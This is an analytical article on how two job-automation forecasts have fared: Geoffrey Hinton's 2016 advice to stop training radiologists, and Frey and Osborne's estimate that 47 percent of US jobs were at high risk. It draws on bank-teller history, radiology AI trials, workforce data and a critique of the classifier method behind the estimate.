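# Hinton on radiologists and Frey and Osborne's 47 percent: how two forecasts of job automation have fared

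## What a forecast of job automation claims, and how it can be tested

A forecast of job automation predicts which work machines will take over from people, and usually also what will happen to the jobs. Such forecasts are much older than computers. In 1589 Elizabeth I refused a patent for a knitting machine because she feared it would ruin the textile trade, and in 1965 the Nobel laureate Herbert Simon predicted that within 20 years machines would be capable of doing any work a man can do, according to Chicago Booth Review's *Why Hasn’t AI Broken the Job Market Yet?* (2026).

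Two forecasts from the 2010s are regularly cited in the debate about AI and work. In 2013 Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael A. Osborne estimated in *The Future of Employment* that 47 percent of US employment was at high risk of computerisation (job automation by computer-controlled equipment), "perhaps over the next decade or two". In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks behind today's AI, said that people should stop training radiologists, the physicians who interpret medical images, because AI would outperform them within five years, or perhaps ten.

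Frey and Osborne estimated that 47 percent of employment was in occupations that machines might be able to take over. Commentators have treated both this estimate and Hinton's forecast as predictions of job loss, which goes beyond what Frey and Osborne claimed. A 2022 US Bureau of Labor Statistics article on automation, for example, equated the figure with a "47-percent decline in the total number of jobs". The evidence needed to refute that prediction is different from the evidence needed to refute Frey and Osborne's estimate.

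### Capability, adoption and employment

Automation eliminates jobs only if a machine can do the work (capability), organisations use it (adoption), and they then need fewer people (employment). A forecaster can be right about one of these and wrong about the next.

A buyer may not adopt a machine just because it can do a job, since price, law, liability and the trouble of reorganizing everything else around it also matter. Fully digital banking in the United States, for instance, needed both software and a 2000 law that gave electronic signatures the same legal standing as ink ones (Schickling 2026, *Vanguard Chief Economist*).

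Adoption also doesn't determine what happens to employment, because an occupation is a bundle of tasks and a machine usually takes over only some of them. Radiologists find abnormalities on scans, but they also check them against the patient's history, judge how urgent they are, and sign the report. James Bessen, an economist at Boston University, notes in *Artificial Intelligence and Jobs* (2019) that law offices adopted software to search documents for litigation, and the number of paralegals went up. Bessen also traced what had happened by 2010 to the 271 detailed occupations in the 1950 US census. Several had vanished, mostly because people stopped wanting the service or a new technology made it obsolete. He could attribute only the disappearance of elevator operators largely to automation.

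### Output and labour per unit of output

The number of people in an occupation is the product of two quantities:

employment = output × labour per unit of output

By definition, employment equals output multiplied by the labor needed per unit of output. Output might be scans read, yards of cloth woven or bank branches staffed. Automation lowers the labor needed per unit, but output can rise or fall, and the Bureau of Labor Statistics complained in 2022 that writers on automation tend to leave out changes in output.

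An imaginary office handles 3,000 cases a year at three hours each, or 9,000 hours in all. One of the three hours goes on a task that software can speed up. If software cuts the time for that task by 30 percent, from 60 minutes to 42, a case takes 2.7 hours, which is 10 percent less labour. If the caseload stays the same, the office needs only 8,100 hours and a tenth of the jobs go. If the caseload rises by about 11 percent, to 3,333, there is again work for all 9,000 hours. If the software instead does the whole task, a case takes two hours, and the office needs 4,500 cases, 50 percent more than it had originally, to keep everyone.

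More generally, if a task takes up a share *s* of working hours and a machine saves a fraction *r* of the time spent on it, output has to rise by *sr*/(1 − *sr*) to keep employment constant. The required increase grows steeply as the machine saves more time. If it saves half of all working hours, output must double, and if it saves 90 percent, output must reach ten times its original level.

The example assumes that the other two hours grow in step with the caseload, but often they won't. Suppose one of them is overhead, so that the office spends 3,000 hours a year on meetings and administration however many cases come in. With the task fully automated, each extra case then adds only one hour of work, and the caseload has to double to 6,000 before everyone is busy. If somebody has to check the software's output, however, automation saves less time than the task's share of the hours suggests,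 and the caseload doesn't have to grow as much.

A lower price can increase output. Demand is elastic when it grows strongly as a service becomes cheaper or faster. Economists measure this by the price elasticity, the percentage by which sales rise when the price falls by 1 percent. Bessen's 2019 chapter gives the simplest case. Let *A* be output per worker, *w* the wage, and *D*(*p*) the amount customers buy at price *p*. Competition passes every saving on to customers, so *p* = *w*/*A*, and employment is *D*(*p*)/*A*. If output per worker rises by 1 percent, the price falls by 1 percent and sales rise by ε percent, where ε is the elasticity. Each sale also needs 1 percent less labour, so employment changes by about ε − 1 percent. It grows if ε is above 1 and shrinks if ε is below 1.

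The threshold of 1 depends on that complete pass-through. If wages are only half the cost of a service, a 10 percent saving in labour lowers the price by 5 percent, but sales still have to rise by 11 percent to keep employment from falling, so the elasticity has to be about 2.

The elasticity of demand also changes over time. Bessen's estimates, which he calls very rough, put it at 2.13 for cotton cloth in 1810 and 0.02 in 1995, and at 3.49 for steel in 1860 and 0.16 in 1982. When cloth was expensive, each fall in price made new uses, such as curtains, worth paying for. Once people had about as much cloth as they wanted, further price cuts increased sales very little. During the nineteenth century, output per worker in US cotton textiles rose nearly thirtyfold and consumption rose a hundredfold, which implies roughly three times as much labour, leaving imports aside. Productivity kept rising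 in the next century, but employment in the broadwoven textile industry fell from over 300,000 production workers in 1958 to 16,000 in 2011, partly because of foreign trade.

Bessen noted two limits to the argument. If a machine replaces people completely, demand for the product no longer creates demand for workers. Beyond ten or twenty years, markets where demand is elastic today may become saturated, as the market for cloth did.

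Output can rise without a fall in price. The Bureau of Labor Statistics includes population growth in its projections, because more people generally buy more of most things. At 1 percent a year, population growth alone would give the invented office its 11 percent in under eleven years. Ageing can also increase demand. If people over 65 use a service three times as often as everyone else, and their share of the population goes from 15 to 20 percent, use rises by nearly 8 percent with no change in price or total population. Chicago Booth Review attributes the demand for radiologists partly to an ageing population. Such growth in demand makes a forecast harder to judge, because the number of workers can stay steady even if the machine saves as much labour per case as the forecaster expected.

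### Cash machines and bank tellers

The standard historical case is the US bank teller. The claim about capability came decades before widespread adoption. Don Wetzel, chief planner at the firm Docutel, recalled in Invention & Technology's *Dollars Ex Machina* that he had told colleagues a machine could perform at least 90 percent of a teller's transactions. Chemical Bank installed the resulting machine in New York in 1969, according to *Automated Teller Machine (ATM)*, a case study from the University of Michigan's Ford School. Autor (2015), in *Why Are There Still So Many Jobs?*, puts the number of cash machines in the country at about 100,000 in 1995 and 400,000 in 2010.

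The number of US bank tellers rose from 500,000 in 1980 to about 550,000 in 2010, according to Autor, an economist at MIT, but their share of all US jobs fell. So the result of testing a forecast can depend on whether the test uses the number of jobs or their share.

Bessen's explanation, in *Toil and Technology* (2015), is that cash machines made a branch cheaper to run by reducing the number of tellers the average urban branch needed, from 20 in 1988 to 13 in 2004. Banks responded by opening more branches, and the number in urban areas rose 43 percent. Tellers spent less of their time handling cash and more of it selling loans and other services to customers they knew.

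With 13 tellers per branch instead of 20, the number of branches had to rise by 54 percent to keep the total number of tellers level. It rose by 43 percent, which implies about 7 percent fewer tellers. This estimate is rough, because averages of this kind do not multiply exactly and the figures leave out branches outside the cities. Still, new urban branches seem to have made up for most, but not all, of the saved labour. Autor mentions a wave of bank deregulation as another reason for the new branches, besides the cash machine, and warns against taking tellers as the model for automation in general.

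Then the number of tellers fell. The Bureau of Labor Statistics counts tellers in several ways that give different totals, so the figures below can be compared within a column but not between columns. The employer survey figures come from the bureau's *Occupational Employment and Wages, 2002*, and from the same survey for May 2007, May 2011 and May 2020. The second column comes from the 2012 and 2026 editions of *Tellers*, a page in the bureau's careers handbook. The full-time figures come from *Employed full time*, a yearly series on FRED, the St. Louis Federal Reserve's data service.

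| Year | Employer survey | Careers handbook | Full-time tellers only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2002 | 526,750 | | 279,000 |
| 2007 | 607,960 | | 342,000 |
| 2010 | | 560,000 | 332,000 |
| 2011 | 544,150 | | 283,000 |
| 2020 | 423,570 | | 225,000 |
| 2025 | | 339,200 | 183,000 |

In the employer survey, the number of tellers rose by 15 percent between 2002 and 2007, but by 2020 it was 30 percent below the 2007 figure. The handbook's count fell by 39 percent between 2010 and 2025, and the bureau projects a further 13 percent decline by 2035. Even so, it expects about 26,800 openings a year, all to replace people who leave. An occupation can shrink for a long time and still need new workers, so a decline alone doesn't justify advice to stop training people for it.

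The cash machine does not explain most of this fall. It had taken over some of the work at the counter, whereas mobile banking made it unnecessary to visit a branch. Schickling reports that 36 percent of bank customers used branches as their main channel in 2007 and 9 percent in 2025. The bureau also attributes the falling number of branches to online banking. Growth in the number of branches had previously kept tellers in work.

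A 1970 prediction that machines would put tellers out of work would have looked foolish in 2007 and fairly shrewd in 2025. The date also affects how well the critics' argument holds up. Bessen's article, published in March 2015, used the tellers to argue that the 47 percent estimate did not mean the loss of nearly half of all jobs. But by 2014 the number of full-time tellers was already 14 percent lower than in 2010, though the series is noisy (it jumps by 31,000 between 2017 and 2018, and it has risen since 2023). The bureau also failed to foresee the decline. In 2012 it projected that teller employment would grow by 1 percent over the decade to 2020. It expected online and mobile banking to reduce demand for tellers but badly underestimated by how much.

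### Early and wrong

A forecast is *early* if the outcome happens in the way the forecaster described, but later than they said. It is *wrong* if the machine never becomes good enough, if organisations decline to use it, or if they use it widely and still need as many people.

By this standard, a prediction in 1970 that cash machines would eliminate tellers was wrong, since banks bought hundreds of thousands of the machines and kept their tellers. A looser prediction, that the automation of routine transactions would eventually shrink the occupation, was early. The same employment figures lead to different verdicts because the predictions are worded differently. The narrower prediction could still prove partly right, because the bureau now expects more capable cash machines and video kiosks to reduce the number of tellers in each branch.

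Under this definition, nobody can establish that a forecast was early until the predicted outcome has happened. Until then, calling it early is another forecast, and a convenient one for the person who made the original. The psychologist Philip Tetlock studied how experts respond when events contradict their forecasts. CXO Advisory's summary of his book on expert political judgment lists "off on timing" among their defences, along with "close call" and "bad luck".

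A firm date limits how long someone can defend a forecast by saying that its time has not yet come. Simon's 20 years ran out in 1985 without the machines he had predicted. Hinton's five years ended in 2021 and the more cautious ten in 2026. Frey and Osborne's "perhaps over the next decade or two", counted from 2013, ends somewhere between 2023 and 2033, and "perhaps" makes even the later date uncertain. Readers have given the period differently, Bessen as "the next decade or so" and the Bureau of Labor Statistics as 2010 to 2030. With an estimate this loosely dated, a defender can say after every year without mass job loss that the time has not yet come.

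In the meantime, researchers can test the steps by which automation is supposed to reduce jobs. They can compare the machine with a specialist on the same task, count the organisations that use it, and measure whether labour per unit of output has fallen there. If use is widespread but labour per unit has hardly changed, that is evidence against the forecast, whatever its date. If labour per unit has dropped and only growing demand has kept people in work, the jobs are safe for as long as demand keeps growing. That growth lasted several generations in cotton cloth and about two decades in bank branches.

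## Hinton's advice to stop training radiologists, and what happened

### The remark and its setting

Hinton made his forecast at a conference in Toronto in November 2016. The conference was called Machine Learning and the Market for Intelligence, according to the podcast Data Skeptic. He compared radiologists to the cartoon coyote that has run off a cliff and hasn't yet looked down. "People should stop training radiologists now," he said, according to the transcript in MRI Questions' *Is the Singularity Near?* He thought it "completely obvious" that deep learning, which trains large neural networks on examples, would "do better than radiologists" within five years, because a network would get "a lot more experience" than a doctor. He allowed that it might take ten years, a period that ended in November 2026, but added that there were plenty of radiologists already.

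Accounts of the setting differ. The economist Joshua Gans, who was there, remembers Hinton sitting with the AI researchers Rich Sutton and Yoshua Bengio, and nobody objecting. In June 2026, Hinton recalled in Big Technology's *He Predicted AI Would Wipe Out Radiologists* (2026) that it was "just a lecture at a hospital", not a public statement. The conference transcript explains the difference. Hinton ended his remark there by saying that he had already said this at a hospital, where "it didn't go down too well". He therefore said it at least twice, and the famous version was public. The remark wasn't a slip, since *AI versus MD* (Mukherjee, 2017) quotes him making the same forecast in an interview, again with ten years as the fallback estimate.

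Gans separates the prediction that AI will do the diagnostic work from the advice to stop training people. Hinton was an expert on the prediction, but to give the advice he also needed to know how quickly hospitals would buy the software, what else radiologists do, and how many scans doctors would order. He also had to look far ahead, because a US radiology residency often lasts five or six years. A doctor who started in 2017 would have finished around Hinton's first deadline, with a whole career left.

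In 2026 Hinton said he had predicted that in about five years radiologists "wouldn't be reading scans anymore", which is a bolder prediction than the one in the transcript. That claim about adoption failed outright, though the claim about capability did better.

### Machines against radiologists

Breast screening provides the best evidence because researchers there have tested AI on ordinary patients instead of selected images. In many national programmes, two radiologists read every mammogram. The Swedish MASAI trial randomly assigned 105,934 women to either that routine or a version with AI. AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows* explains that the software scored each mammogram from 1 to 10 for cancer risk. One radiologist read the scans that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10.

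Screening with AI found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 with standard reading, and cut radiologists' reading by 44 percent, according to the 2026 review *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*. Almost all of that reduction came from dropping the second reader. About 90 percent of the scans went to a single radiologist, according to another review, *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening*. This cut the average number of readings per scan from 2 to about 1.1, though a radiologist still looked at every mammogram. In Korea's programme, one radiologist already reads each scan, so this design would have had no second reading to cut.

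Finding more cancers is not always better, since some would never have harmed anyone. A stricter test counts interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between screening rounds after a normal result. HealthDay's *AI-Supported Mammography Screening Noninferior to Double Reading for Interval Cancer Rate* (2026) reports 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without. This is the 12 percent cut in AusDoc's headline. But with about 53,000 women in each group, that is roughly 82 cancers against 93, a difference that chance could easily produce. The trial established that AI-supported screening was non-inferior, meaning not worse by more than a margin fixed in advance.

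MASAI tested radiologists using AI software. The ScreenTrustCAD trial tested Hinton's claim more directly, because it also compared AI alone with two radiologists. The AI found 0.98 times as many cancers as the pair (95 percent confidence interval 0.93 to 1.04). It roughly equalled two specialists on this task, which is impressive but short of the better performance Hinton predicted.

Trials in real clinics matter because software that does well in experiments can fail in practice. In *AI isn't replacing radiologists* (Works in Progress, September 2025), Mousa describes an earlier generation of mammography software that did well in experiments in the 1990s. By 2010 US clinics used it on about 74 percent of mammograms. But a study of 430,000 screenings from 43 clinics found that the seven clinics that had adopted the software did 20 percent more biopsies and detected no more cancer. Mousa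 also cites a study of 27 mammogram readers in which accuracy on a test set had almost no correlation with accuracy on live patients, which suggests that test scores are a poor basis for comparing doctors with machines.

That caution applies to *RADAR*, a model that Alibaba's research institute and a Chinese university hospital published in September 2026. It looks for 146 findings in 18 parts of the body on abdominal CT scans. On nearly 40,000 real examinations it scored 0.913, where 1 means perfectly separating patients with a condition from those without and 0.5 is guessing. Its average accuracy was higher than that of 23 of the 26 radiologists it was compared with, according to Sina's *诺奖得主Hinton预言十年后 阿里通用医疗影像AI登Science正刊* (2026). With the model's help, the radiologists caught about 10 percent more disease and took at least 30 percent less time. This is close to what Hinton described,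 but only for abdominal CT scans.

General-purpose chatbots have improved fast from a low base. *Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)* (2025) tested five leading models on 50 difficult cases. Radiologists got 83 percent right and the best model about 30 percent. Within three months Google's Gemini 3.0 Pro reached 57 percent, according to *Gemini 3.0 Pro Surpasses Radiology Trainees on Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)*.

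The same Indian laboratory then built a second version with 200 cases and tested 16 models. This time, confident wrong answers lost points but "I don't know" did not. Radiologists scored 988.7 out of 2,000 and the best model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, scored 758, according to The Decoder's *AI chatbots reading X-rays can be dangerously confident even when they're wrong*. On accuracy alone, Gemini 3 Pro had nearly caught up with the radiologists. Most of the remaining gap therefore comes from judging when to hand a case over, a skill that matters a great deal in a hospital and that Hinton's remark left out.

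General models may be the wrong ones to compare with radiologists. *A frontier machine intelligence for human neuroimaging* (Hollon, 2026) describes Neuro-VL, a model trained on nearly a million brain and nerve imaging studies from routine care. It outperformed leading general models at diagnosing abnormalities and writing reports. This result doesn't show how it compares with radiologists, but it suggests that scores like those on *Radiology's Last Exam* understate what specialised training can do.

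RADAR's training data also bear on Hinton's reasoning about experience. Jeff Chang, a former emergency radiologist who co-founded an AI company, spent a decade reading 150 to 200 studies per night shift. At 200 shifts a year, he would have read 300,000 to 400,000 studies, while RADAR learned from just over 400,000 examinations. So for years the machine's advantage in experience was smaller than Hinton assumed, because hospitals keep their scans private and somebody usually had to label them by hand. RADAR avoided the hand labelling by learning directly from reports radiologists had already written.

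As a forecast of capability, five years was too short. By 2021 some models had beaten radiologists on benchmarks, including CheXNet, a 2017 model that outperformed a panel of them at spotting pneumonia on chest X-rays. But models of that kind often did much worse at hospitals other than the one that supplied their training data. Ten years was much closer. By late 2026 machines equalled or beat most specialists on some large and important kinds of scan, though nobody had shown this for radiology as a whole.

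### Jobs, pay and training places

Hinton's advice has held up poorly. The number of active US radiologists has grown by about 10 percent in ten years, according to the health economist Christoph Herpfer, cited in *A decade after the ‘Godfather of AI’ said radiologists were obsolete* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). Mousa reports that radiology residency programmes offered a record 1,208 places in 2025, 4 percent more than the year before. In May 2026 the recruitment site RadBoard.io counted 7,469 open jobs for radiologists, 1,470 of them open for more than 60 days.

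Mousa gives radiologists' average pay in 2025 as $520,000, over 48 percent more than in 2015. Quiroz-Gutierrez cites a survey by the medical website Medscape that put it at $571,000 for 2025, up 9 percent in a year. The two figures are consistent if Mousa's is for 2024. Neither is adjusted for inflation. US consumer prices rose by roughly a third over the decade, so the real increase to Mousa's figure was closer to a tenth. The market is healthy, but less strong than the unadjusted figures imply.

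The American College of Radiology projects steady growth in the workforce through 2055, according to a New York Times article quoted in New Savanna's *Are radiologists here to stay?* (2025). Knowable Magazine's *AI won't replace radiologists but will change their jobs* puts the expected growth at 26 percent or more over three decades, or about 0.8 percent a year. Such projections deserve some suspicion, because the official 2012 projection for bank tellers missed a collapse that had already begun.

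Press reports sometimes also cite a shortage of radiologic technologists, who operate the scanners. O'Donnell and Jones (2026), in *Geoffrey Hinton said to stop training radiologists*, write that the San Francisco Bay Area has about 600 fewer technologists than a labour market its size would normally have. Hinton's forecast was about the doctors who read the scans, so this shortage counts against it only as a sign that demand for imaging is strong.

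Demand has grown faster than the workforce. Radiology caseloads rose 25 percent between 2018 and early 2025, according to a journal study that Quiroz-Gutierrez cites. At Herpfer's rate of growth, the number of radiologists rose by about 7 percent over the same period. If the 25 percent refers to all cases, each radiologist now handles about 17 percent more of them. Labour per case has fallen, but caseloads have grown enough that the number of radiologists has still risen. How much of the fall is due to AI is unclear. Output per head also rises when overworked doctors work faster, and Chang describes colleagues who have to read more studies every year for lower fees and who burn out.

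Training takes five years, so if hospitals had taken Hinton's advice and admitted no new residents from 2017, five annual groups of new radiologists would be missing by now. If each group was somewhat smaller than the record intake of 2025, there would be 5,000 to 6,000 fewer radiologists, on top of the more than 7,000 jobs that employers are already trying to fill.

Training programmes didn't take Hinton's advice, but some students may have. A resident writing in The New Republic, who was in college in 2016, knows "at least a few people" who chose other careers because of such predictions. Tonie Reincke, a Texas radiologist, worries that talk of replacement still discourages medical students and could make the shortage worse. The record number of training places doesn't refute these anecdotes, because it measures how many trainees hospitals want, not how many students apply. But Reincke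 also calls radiology one of the most competitive programmes in American medicine, which would be unlikely if the forecast had deterred many students.

### Why hospitals kept hiring

Most of the tools on sale do one task on one type of image, such as checking chest CTs for lung nodules. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had cleared over 700 radiology models by the time of Mousa's article, many more than the hundred or so that Hinton mentioned in 2026. But about 60 percent of them deal with stroke, breast cancer or lung cancer, which account for a minority of scans. To cover a day's work, a radiologist would have to switch between dozens of programs. Models like RADAR may remove this obstacle, but they arrived too recently to have affected employment.

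Regulation and insurance also favour keeping a physician in charge. The FDA lets a company sell a tool that assists a physician, who still reads the scan and signs the report, if the tool performs as well as those already on the market. Software that works without a physician must meet a much higher standard, including proof that it will reject images it can't read reliably, and a retrained model needs new approval. Medicare and Medicaid, the big public insurance programmes, pay for a scan only if a licensed physician does the final reading. Malpractice insurers often exclude diagnoses made by software alone, because one faulty program can harm thousands of patients before anyone notices.

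Even software that read images perfectly would replace only part of a radiologist's job. Mousa cites a 2012 study of three hospitals in which radiologists spent 36 percent of their time interpreting images and the rest supervising examinations, talking to other doctors, teaching and doing similar work. The figure is old and covers only hospital staff. A reader of the article objected that many radiologists now work remotely and do little except read images, and Chang's night shifts sound similar. These radiologists are at far higher risk of being replaced because reading takes up most of their time.

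If radiologists do spend 36 percent of their working time reading scans, the arithmetic of the invented office applies almost unchanged. Software that cut reading time by 30 percent, as RADAR did in its test, would save about 11 percent of all working hours. Caseloads would have to grow 12 percent to keep everyone employed, which would take less than four years at the recent pace. If software did all the reading, caseloads would have to grow 56 percent, which would take about 14 years. These estimates depend on other duties growing in step with the number of scans.

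When radiologists read scans faster, doctors may order more of them. After hospitals replaced film with digital images in the early 2000s, radiologists at Vancouver General became 27 percent more productive on plain X-rays and 98 percent more productive on CT within a year. The time taken to report on emergency patients who had been sent home fell from 76 hours to 38. Mousa writes that nobody lost a job, and between 2000 and 2008 the use of imaging per insured patient in the United States rose 60 percent. Doctors began to order whole-body CT scans more widely, having previously kept them for exceptional trauma cases. It is harder to tell whether AI is now having the same effect, because the population is also ageing and more people have health insurance.

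### What the disputants can claim

Hinton has revised the forecast twice in public. In May 2025 he told the New York Times that he had focused too narrowly on image analysis and had the timing wrong but the direction right, according to The Decoder's *Geoffrey Hinton's wildly overconfident AI prediction failed*. In June 2026 he went further and called it "a bad prediction". He had overlooked that demand for health care is elastic, so making scans cheaper to read leads to more scans. He had also misunderstood the job, because he based his idea of a radiologist on a former student who didn't much like people and had found a post where he only interpreted scans.

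When the interviewer suggested that he had just been early, Hinton agreed: "way early". He still expects AI to read nearly all scans eventually, with radiologists consulted on a few tricky ones. Asked whether there would then be more radiologists or fewer, he said he didn't know. His uncertainty is reasonable, because elastic demand for scans tends to increase the number of jobs while AI reading tends to reduce it. Extra scans keep radiologists busy only while radiologists read them. Once AI reads nearly all scans, the number of jobs depends on how much other work each scan creates for radiologists, as well as on the demand for scans.

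People have called radiologists the canary in the coal mine for AI and jobs. Gans argues that a dead canary may have died of something other than gas, but a live one means that the air is safe, and this one is "well and truly alive". That inference holds only if radiologists have been exposed to the kind of AI that is supposed to threaten jobs. About half of US radiologists use AI in some capacity, according to AuntMinnie's *Replacing radiologists doesn’t remove risk*, mostly narrow tools whose output a doctor signs off on. Radiologists' prosperity is good evidence that such tools don't quickly destroy an occupation. It is weaker evidence about software that reads whole scans unsupervised, or about occupations, such as programming, that licensing rules don't protect.

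Jensen Huang, the head of the chip maker Nvidia, says that people who predicted the end of radiology confused the task of reading scans with the whole job. The distinction is sound, and Hinton has conceded as much, but it doesn't settle how many people the remaining work requires. If a third of the work disappears, a department could keep all its staff and let them spend more time with patients and colleagues, as Herpfer expects, or it could cut posts. Huang also has an interest in promoting the optimistic view, since Nvidia's customers are the companies building AI.

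Some employers would choose to cut radiologists' jobs. Mitchell Katz, who runs New York City's public hospital system, said in 2026 that "we could replace a great deal of radiologists with AI at this moment" if regulations allowed it. The reply in AuntMinnie was that this would only shift the risk of errors onto patients. ScreenTrustCAD gives Katz's claim some support for mammograms, and RADAR may do the same for abdominal CT. There is little evidence for the rest of radiology, and few American hospitals have a reason to gather more as long as Medicare pays only when a physician does the final read.

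## How Frey and Osborne arrived at 47 percent

*The Future of Employment* came out as an Oxford working paper in September 2013 and in the journal *Technological Forecasting and Social Change* in 2017. Frey and Osborne collected expert opinions on 70 occupations and used a statistical model to extend those opinions to 632 more. They relied on opinions because few employers had yet adopted the technology in question, so there was no employment data to learn from.

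Frey and Osborne took their descriptions of occupations from O*NET, the US Labor Department's database of the tasks, skills and abilities that each occupation requires. It lists tasks in words and rates occupations on common scales, such as one for manual dexterity. On that scale, screwing in a light bulb is rated low, packing oranges into crates as fast as possible medium, and open-heart surgery high. The 702 occupations they studied covered 138 million jobs in 2010, about 97 percent of US employment.

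### Seventy labels and nine variables

Frey and Osborne picked the 70 occupations they felt surest about and went through them with a group of machine-learning researchers. They gave an occupation a 1 if they thought someone could specify all its tasks well enough for state-of-the-art computer-controlled equipment to perform them, assuming that big data was available, and a 0 otherwise. The 37 occupations that got a 1 included cashiers, taxi drivers, paralegals and loan officers, while the 33 that got a 0 included dentists, clergy, plumbers and waiters.

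To score the other occupations, they needed a theory of what makes a job hard to automate. They settled on three engineering bottlenecks and chose nine O*NET ratings to represent them:

- perception and manipulation: finger dexterity, manual dexterity, and work in cramped spaces or awkward positions
- creative intelligence: originality, and knowledge of the fine arts
- social intelligence: social perceptiveness, negotiation, persuasion, and assisting and caring for others

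In 2013 robots were bad at handling irregular objects and moving around cluttered homes. Programmers could not say precisely enough what makes an idea valuable, and chat programs failed to pass for human even in typed conversation. Frey and Osborne expected these bottlenecks to protect jobs for at least a decade or two. The point about typed conversation is now out of date. Ten years later they concluded that generative AI had widened the scope of automation, according to the Oxford Martin School's *Generative AI can potentially disrupt labour markets say Oxford experts*. They now thought remote jobs were more exposed and expected in-person communication to become more valuable.

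### From labels to probabilities

The model turns an occupation's nine ratings into a probability in two steps. A function *f* first combines them into a single number, which can be negative or positive. The logistic formula then converts that number into a probability between 0 and 1:

P(automatable) = 1 / (1 + exp(−*f*))

If *f* is 0, the probability is 0.5. If *f* is 0.85, it is 0.70, and if *f* is 3, it is 0.95.

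The simplest choice for *f* is a weighted sum of the nine ratings, which gives ordinary logistic regression. In that model, a given increase in the originality rating changes *f* by the same amount, whatever else the job involves. Frey and Osborne got better results with a Gaussian process classifier, which averages over a wide range of smooth functions and gives most weight to those that fit the labels. An occupation's probability therefore depends mainly on the labelled occupations with similar ratings. If no labelled occupation has similar ratings, the probability stays near 0.5.

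Frey and Osborne tested the classifier by training it on a random half of the 70 occupations and comparing its predictions with the labels of the other half. They repeated this 100 times. They measured success by the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUC), which is the chance that a randomly chosen occupation labelled 1 gets a higher score than a randomly chosen one labelled 0. Guessing would give 0.5. The classifier averaged 0.894, and the linear model averaged 0.827.

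The classifier put about 89 of every 100 such pairs in the same order as the researchers had. This shows that the researchers' labels followed a consistent pattern in the nine ratings, but not that machines were able to do the jobs. If the researchers had consistently overrated machines, the classifier would have learned their labels just as easily. Frey and Osborne acknowledged that whether an occupation is truly computerisable "can be judged only once an occupation is computerised".

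They then trained the model on all 70 labels and scored all 702 occupations, including those 70. Because they treated the labels as fallible, a score could contradict a label. Six of the 70 occupations scored on the opposite side of 0.5 from their label. For example, surveyors were labeled 1 but scored 0.38, and maids and housekeeping cleaners were labeled 0 but scored 0.69.

The most striking of these were waiters, who were labelled 0 but given 0.94 by the algorithm. Osborne and Frey (2018) argued in *Automation and the future of work* that the algorithm had been proved right when Eatsa, a restaurant chain without waiters, opened in 2016. But Eatsa showed only that some restaurants can do without waiters, not that machines can do everything waiters do. *The Future of Employment Revisited* (Stephany and Lorenz, 2021) surveyed experts in Austria, whose views were closer to the original label.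 Only 18 percent expected machines to take over a significant part of waiters' tasks within ten years.

### The cut-offs

Frey and Osborne called an occupation high risk if its probability of computerisation was above 0.7, low risk if it was below 0.3, and medium risk in between. Telemarketers (0.99), bank tellers (0.98) and drivers of heavy trucks (0.79) were all high risk. Frey and Osborne added up 2010 US employment in each group and found 47 percent in the high-risk group, 19 percent in the medium-risk group and 33 percent in the low-risk group (the figures don't add up to 100 because of rounding).

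If two occupations have a million workers each and score 0.72 and 0.68, the first adds a million jobs to the headline figure and the second adds none, even though their scores are nearly the same. Weighting each job by its probability would instead add 720,000 and 680,000. In the actual data, carpenters, at 0.72, count towards the 47 percent, while maids and delivery drivers, both at 0.69, do not.

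Coelli and Borland (2019), in *Behind the headline number*, calculated how much the result depends on the cut-off. They left out the self-employed, so their figure at the 0.7 cut-off is 48.2 percent instead of 47. They also fitted a linear logistic model to the same labels and ratings.

| Cut-off | Share of employees above it, Frey and Osborne's scores | Share above it, linear logistic model |
|---|---|---|
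| 0.5 | 64.2% | 57.5% |
| 0.6 | 59.7% | 55.7% |
| 0.7 | 48.2% | 53.9% |
| 0.8 | 42.6% | 49.3% |
| 0.9 | 31.2% | 37.6% |

Nothing in Frey and Osborne's method favors a cut-off of 0.7 over other values. Their estimate would have been about 60 percent with a cut-off of 0.6 and about 43 percent with 0.8.

Frey and Osborne gave physicians and surgeons a 0.0042 probability of automation, the fifteenth-lowest of the 702 occupations, so they did not share the view of doctors that Hinton expressed three years later. But their list has no separate entry for radiologists. The score is for physicians in general, who spend much of their time caring for patients and persuading them, and it may be a poor fit for a radiologist who reads scans all night.

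### What the number was supposed to mean

Frey and Osborne hedged their "decade or two" by also calling the period "some unspecified number of years". They wrote that they made no attempt to estimate how many jobs would actually be automated. That number would depend on wages, the price of machines, regulation and public resistance, none of which they modelled. They also left out new kinds of work, and cases in which automating some tasks frees people to do others.

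Frey and Osborne were bolder elsewhere in the paper. They said they would argue that "legal writing and truck driving will soon be automated". They suggested reading the probabilities as a "rough timeline", with high-scoring occupations being automated "relatively soon", followed by a "technological plateau" and later a second wave. They also wrote that the work of software engineers "may soon largely be computerisable", although their table gave application developers a probability of only 0.042.

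The timeline is the weakest of these claims. A score of 0.95 means an occupation's ratings closely resemble those of occupations labelled 1, and it contains no information about dates. Coelli and Borland argue that the supposed plateau is probably an artefact. The labels were all 0 or 1, split about evenly, and a logistic model fitted to them tends to push scores towards 0 and 1.

In 2018 Osborne and Frey wrote that their study "wasn't even a prediction" and did not address the pace of automation. That is hard to reconcile with the study's use of "soon" and "the next decade or two". The Oxford Martin School's *Robot-proof* (2019) called the study a "startling prediction". Seven years after the study's publication, Frey told the New Statesman that it was "the most methodologically solid prediction out there", while insisting on the difference between jobs at risk and jobs that will disappear.

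Osborne and Frey also defended the size of the number. Over 40 percent of the workforce was in agriculture in 1900 and less than 2 percent is now, so they argued that somebody making a similar assessment in 1900 would probably have arrived at a similar figure. This comparison makes 47 percent believable as a long-run estimate, but it doesn't support a forecast for the next decade or two, because farm employment took far longer than that to shrink.

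### Objections to the labels and scores

Accountants and auditors got a 1, which meant that equipment available in 2013 could do all their work if it had enough data. O*NET lists 17 tasks for them, including interviewing workers, supervising audits and recommending changes to management. Coelli and Borland concluded that the machine-learning experts did not know the job well. They also argued that AI was unlikely to replace people in interpreting financial information. That argument looks much weaker now than it did in 2019, but the label was about 2013 equipment, so it was still wrong if that equipment could not do the work.

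Coelli and Borland also objected to the phrase about big data because somebody has to gather the data, and in many skilled jobs that is part of the work. Twelve of the 13 non-routine cognitive occupations labelled 1 had average or higher ratings for "getting information". They also suspected that technologists overrate technology, much as surgeons have tended to overrate their own treatments.

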